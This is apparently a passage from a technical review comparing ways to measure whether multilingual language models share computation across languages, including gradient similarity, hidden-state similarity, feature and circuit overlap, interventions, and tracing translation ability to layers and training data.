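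Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Interference Matrix*, measured interference between languages by comparing losses rather than gradients. They trained small two-layer models on each of 83 languages alone and on every pair, and computed how much adding the second language changed the loss on the first. The loss rose in every case but one, in which adding Croatian slightly lowered the loss on Bosnian. All the models trained for 10,000 steps, so a language probably received less training in a pair than alone, which may explain some of the increase.

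Interference was lower between languages with the same script, but not between languages of the same family. It also depended on direction. For example, adding Welsh to training did little harm to other languages, but adding other languages hurt performance on Welsh. The cosine similarity of two gradients is the same in both directions, so it can't capture this difference. Alastruey and colleagues say it is unclear how accurately gradient similarity estimates interference. They found that the similarity of sentence embeddings didn't predict their results, but they did not run the same test on gradients.

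## How the evidence from gradients compares with other tests of sharing

Most research on whether languages share computation compares the activations for two languages, the features or circuits active in each, or the effect of disabling part of the network, rather than gradients. These tests can give different results for the same model because each measures a different aspect of sharing.

### Similar hidden states

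Comparing hidden states takes the least compute of these tests, because it needs only one forward pass per sentence and no further training, but it can mislead. In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, the average cosine between the hidden states of a sentence and its translation rose steeply between layers 4 and 6 of the English–Finnish models, stayed high in the middle layers and fell after layer 22 of 24. The cosine between random English and Finnish sentences followed the same curve, so much of the rise did not depend on meaning. Translations were still more similar than random pairs, but this was also true in an untrained model. The researchers suspect that tokens shared by both sentences, such as names, cause this gap.

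They therefore also used a measure that first finds the linear transformations that maximize the correlation between the two languages' hidden states. The score peaked at about 0.7 in all four models, well above the scores for the untrained model and shuffled pairs, so training did create something common to the two languages. But this measure, like the rotation of Wu and colleagues, can give a high score to activations that the network's own weights would have to treat differently.

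The share of translated text in training hardly affected the final similarity, and it also made little difference to the number of neurons that respond alike to English and Finnish. In each of the four models, between 50,696 and 51,051 of the 132,096 neurons were poor at distinguishing the two languages. Translated text reduced the number of strongly Finnish neurons from 496 in the model without translations to between 398 and 437 in the others. However, the number of language-specific neurons grew through most of training in all four models, so it is a doubtful measure of how well the languages are aligned.

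The one clear effect of translated text appeared early in training. The researchers computed a vector from the hidden states of 997 translated sentence pairs and added it to every layer, which made the models continue English stories in Finnish. During the first 20,000 of about 95,000 steps, this intervention reduced coherence least in the model trained with 5% translated text. By the end of training, all four models wrote fluent Finnish under the intervention. The filters missed some translations in ordinary web text, so even the 0% model's training data may have included a few.

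Similarity scores from hidden states and gradients agreed closely in the experiments of Blum and colleagues, where either one predicted transfer. But in the balanced clones of Schäfer and colleagues, hidden states were far more similar than gradients. To tell which measure is right, we need a network where we already know what the two languages have in common.

### Arithmetic in two languages

After learning only addition, Riemenschneider and Frank's arithmetic models used nearly the same eight dimensions of activation space for the answers in both languages, but the two languages' activations for the same answer were almost at right angles.

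The reason is that one can rename the numbers of the second language without making any sum wrong, and the possible renamings follow a simple rule. Multiply each number being added by *k* and add δ, and multiply each answer by *k* and add 2δ. All results wrap around at 113. Every sum is still correct, because

(ka + δ) + (kb + δ) = k(a + b) + 2δ

With *k* = 2 and δ = 1, for example, 3 + 5 = 8 becomes 7 + 11 = 18. Only renamings of this form work. If a renaming applies σ to the numbers being added and τ to the answers, then τ(a + b) must equal σ(a) + σ(b). Setting *b* to 0 gives τ(a) = σ(a) + σ(0). Substituting this back shows that σ(x) − σ(0) preserves addition, and with a prime number of values, only multiplication by a constant does that. The 112 choices of *k* and 113 of δ give 12,656 renamings.

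The known solution to this task shows how the numbers can fail to match. A small transformer represents each number as an angle on each of several circles and adds by rotating, as on a clock face. Two languages could use the same circles but start counting from different points.

The same algebra shows how the other operations rule out renamings. In subtraction, the two δs cancel, so the answers can change only by being multiplied by *k*, which leaves 0 unchanged. Picking the larger number rules out the remaining renamings. For instance, doubling turns 60 and 50 into 7 and 100, so the larger number is no longer the renamed 60.

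Riemenschneider and Frank trained 20 models for each of five combinations of tasks. The transfer columns give the accuracy of a classifier trained in one language and tested in the other (guessing gives 50%).

| Tasks learned | Possible renamings | Answers with a fixed identity | Average cosine | Transfer, "is it 0?" | Transfer, "is it 1?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 12,656 | none | 0.015 | 49% | 49% |
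| Addition, learned twice | 12,656 | none | 0.003 | 49% | 55% |
| Subtraction | 12,656 | 0 | −0.008 | 85% | 49% |
| Addition and subtraction | 112 | 0 | 0.039 | 81% | 52% |
| Addition and larger number | 1 | all | 0.843 | 78% | 77% |

The second row is a control, in which a second copy of addition gives the model more training and another task but no new information about which number is which. It changed almost nothing. Another check changed the network instead of the task, so that each language uses the same vector for a number as an input and as an answer. The two renaming rules then have to be identical, so δ must be 0 and the identity of 0 becomes fixed even for addition. In 35 of 40 cases, zero in one language most often came out as zero in the other, compared with 1 of 40 without this change.

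Even when numbers don't match between the languages, the correspondence can be systematic. In 9 of the 20 subtraction models, zero matched in one direction between the languages but not in the other. In the direction that failed, the model gave the same wrong number for an average of 95% of the equations whose answer is zero.

Riemenschneider and Frank did not compute gradients, so any conclusion about gradient cosines has to be inferred from their results. By the product formula for one token and one weight matrix, a gradient cosine can't be high if the activations are nearly at right angles. Their figure of 0.015 can't be put directly into that formula, because it comes from activations averaged over all sums with the same answer, with each language's mean subtracted. A gradient uses the raw activations, including any part that all answers have in common. Apart from this common part, the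 gradients for the same sum in the two languages would probably be almost unrelated in the addition-only models, at least in weights close to the output, and much more similar in the models that also compare numbers.

If so, a gradient study of the addition-only models would find little sharing, while deleting the common dimensions shows that both languages depend on them. Both results would be correct, because the gradients depend on the positions of the numbers and the deletion tests the space that contains them. Transfer depended on the positions, which favours strict measures such as the gradient cosine for predicting it. A study of shared machinery could compare each sum's gradient with those of every sum in the other language, because the closest match might be a different sum.

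The activation cosine may also overstate how similar the gradients are. Riemenschneider and Frank ran sums in one language and compared only the scores for the other language's numbers. The right answer scored highest in 12.5% of cases, even in the models with a cosine of 0.843. The output weights of the two languages evidently respond differently to similar activations. The backward signal near the output is a combination of those weights, so it could differ between the languages too.

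### Overlap of learned features

A single activation seldom corresponds to one concept, so researchers train a second network to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then count the features that are active in both languages.

Harrasse and colleagues, in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, looked for shared features in models with 68 million and 178 million parameters, trained on mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese that were between 20% and 90% English. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that reproduces the output of the feedforward layers from features that can each affect several later layers. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages. In the 12-layer models, the scores were low in the first layers,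 rose in the middle and fell again towards the output, whatever the mixture. A model trained without English had the same pattern, but the four-layer models did not.

The paper also reports what share of one language's frequent features belong to another language. The overlap with English rose from about 77% in the model with 20% English to 84% in the one with 90%, and in the 20% model the other languages overlapped with each other by about 89%. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the paper's definition, which assigns a feature to a language if at least half of the text sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could then belong to two languages only if exactly half of its sequences came from each, so the overlap should be close to zero. The scores for individual features are therefore better evidence.

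Feature overlap also covers only the part of the computation that the features reproduce. Harrasse and colleagues stopped training their transcoders once the features explained more than 70% of the variation in the layers' outputs. If the model processes the languages differently in the unexplained part, feature overlap can't show it.

A feature that is active in both languages need not do the same job in both. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by swapping. They had five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters solve school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and kept only the problems that a model solved in all six. They trained a network to describe each hidden state with 128 active features. Then they compared a model's solutions to the same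 problem in two languages, at the same distance from the end, and:

1. found the features that were active in both;
2. replaced their values in one language with the values from the other, leaving everything else unchanged;
3. ran the remaining layers and measured how much the probabilities of the next token changed per swapped feature.

If the features are interchangeable, the probabilities should hardly change. For comparison, Bogdanov and Huang trained a second version of the feature network to produce similar features for the same problem in every language. This raised the geometric similarity between languages at nearly every layer. The table gives the average increase and the number of layers where the new features were more interchangeable than the original features.

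| Model | Features shared at first | Increase in similarity | Layers with more interchangeable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

Similarity increased most in Llama, but the features became more interchangeable in fewer than half of its layers. Across all five models, greater similarity came with greater interchangeability in 39 of 78 layers, which is no better than chance, although the result was consistent within the Qwen models.

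Gemma had by far the most shared features, but that may mean very little. As a control, Bogdanov and Huang took the replacement values from a different maths problem, which in most models disrupted the output more than values from the same problem did. With Gemma's original features, the two sets of values were almost equally disruptive (0.0081 and 0.0088 per feature), because about 90% of its features are active in both languages whatever the problem is. In the earliest Gemma layer they tested, swapping the shared features changed the most likely next token 63% of the time, partly because the swap replaced almost all of the 128 active features, compared with about eight in Llama.

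The most consistently shared features in all the models mark the end of a sentence or the verb that introduces the answer, not the steps of the calculation. Punctuation can raise gradient cosines in the same way.

### Overlap of circuits

Overlap between circuits has to be judged against the overlap one should expect anyway. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared the circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions, in five models. For each example, they estimated the importance of every attention head and feedforward block and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept in at least half of its examples.

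The circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 components each would share about 72. Disabling another task's circuit reduced accuracy on a task almost as much as disabling the task's own circuit, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were feedforward blocks. One of the other three was an attention head that mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text.

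An overlap of 0.56 between the English and French circuits for the same task would be no higher than the overlap between the circuits for addition and science questions. Studies of shared circuits therefore need unrelated tasks as a baseline, just as gradient studies need unrelated sentences.

Counting individual neurons instead of whole blocks shows little overlap, even between examples of the same task. The neurons that recurred across a task's examples made up only 3.9% of a typical example's circuit. A sentence and its translation could therefore share few neurons simply because any two examples do, even in one language. The circuits are still specific to their tasks, since disabling a task's own neurons reduced accuracy by 29.4 points more than disabling another task's. Li and Subramani also tried features from a sparse autoencoder in one model, and the results were much like those for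 neurons.

The result also depends on the method. The figures above come from multiplying the change in a component's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. A second technique replaces the gradient with another backward signal. For the same tasks, its circuits overlapped with those from the first technique by only 0.23, which is less than the overlap between different tasks under a single technique.

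### Why interventions are different

Hidden states, features and circuit overlap all describe an unmodified network. Two languages can produce similar activations that later layers don't use, or activate the same feature for different purposes. An intervention tests directly whether both languages depend on one part of the network, by changing that part and measuring the output in each language.

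A gradient also describes cause and effect, but only for very small changes. In the toy network with three weights, the English loss is 4 and its gradient for *c* is −8. Deleting *c* lowers it from 2 to 0, which would raise the loss by 16, to 20, if the gradient stayed constant. The loss would actually be 36, because the output would be 0 and the target is 6.

The error can be much worse. Suppose a unit outputs its input, capped at 1, and the input is a weight of 5 times an activation of 1. Small changes to the weight don't affect the output, so its gradient is 0, but deleting the weight lowers the output from 1 to 0. Even if the network needed this weight to process both languages, the weight would contribute nothing to the cosine of their gradients.

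Disabling any part of a network does some damage, so intervention experiments need a control. Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set of components of the same number and type. Deleting eight random dimensions lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points in the arithmetic models that also compared numbers and by 0.1 points in the addition-only models, so the same deletion is weaker evidence in the former.

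A successful intervention also doesn't identify a unique mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every possible explanation. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own. They also tested two algorithms by swapping the neurons' activations between inputs and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching their steps to neurons. If disabling a component harms a network's performance in both English and French, both depend on it, but they may use it in different algorithms.

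The result of an intervention also depends on which features are changed. Harrasse and colleagues gave the model trained on 90% English data an Arabic prompt asking for the opposite of "men", and it answered incorrectly. A group of features for men and women, active for most of the other languages, was inactive. Adding these features and weakening those that copy "men" from the prompt produced the right answer, so the later layers could use the features in Arabic even though the model had not activated them itself. But the researchers needed to know which features to add, and they tried strengths from 1 to 30 to find one that worked.

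One backward pass gives the effect of a small change to each parameter, so a gradient comparison doesn't require a hypothesis about which parameters to test. Li and Subramani's models have between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and feedforward blocks, and disabling each in turn would take one run per component for each example. Doing the same for every weight in the main clone model of Schäfer and colleagues would take 85 million runs per example. A gradient comparison also doesn't depend on a second network that reproduces only part of the computation. It can therefore narrow down where to intervene.

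### Tracing translation back to layers and data

In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) combined a gradient-based method with interventions to study how a model learns to translate. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages, with half the text in English, and saved 200 checkpoints, one every 185 million tokens. They had each checkpoint translate single words between all 72 ordered pairs of languages.

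At first the model mostly copied. When asked to translate the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken) into French, it produced "irréparable", which begins with the same token. Copying accounted for up to 56.3% of its answers when it had been trained on between 7 and 15 billion tokens. It first correctly translated words that share no tokens with their translations at around 11 billion tokens, and its final accuracy was 32.1%.

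To find out which parts of the model were responsible, Körner and colleagues used ExPLAIND, a method that divides the loss on a prediction among the training steps, parameters and training examples. A negative contribution means that training on an example made the prediction more likely through its effect on a particular parameter. Like the method of Pruthi and colleagues, ExPLAIND adds up influence over training. At each checkpoint, Körner and colleagues added translated text to the training batches and compared its influence on two answers to the same question, the copied word and the correct translation.

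According to the decomposition, the attention weights that determine what information passes between tokens in layers 0 to 2 did most to promote copying early in training. Changing these weights directly confirmed this. Doubling them almost tripled copying in the final model. Halving them reduced copying and lowered translation accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, mostly on words where copying gave the right answer.

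According to the decomposition, layers 6 to 9 suppressed copying later in training, so strengthening them should have reduced it. Instead, doubling their weights doubled copying of the word to be translated and tripled copying of words from the examples in the prompt. Halving the weights quadrupled copying from the examples. The method found layers that matter for copying but didn't correctly identify what they do. Körner and colleagues suggest that these layers control both whether the model copies and where it copies from. They also warn that the decomposition doesn't predict the effects of changing the model or its data.

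Another experiment tested when the middle layers, where other studies locate the shared computation, were ready. It replaced the first ten and last eight layers of earlier checkpoints with those of the final model, so only the six middle layers came from the checkpoint. With middle layers from 18.8 billion tokens, about halfway through training, the combined model reached 90% of the final model's accuracy, and with those from 25 billion tokens it reached 98%. Later progress in translation therefore came mostly from the layers near the input and output.

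It is less clear how the middle layers learned to translate. How often a word and its translation occurred in the training text, separately and together, explained less than 9% of the variation in when the model first translated the word correctly. Körner and colleagues suspect that translations scattered through the training text play a larger part, but did not train a model without them. The experiments with English–Finnish models included such a comparison, and the deliberately added translations mattered mainly early in training.
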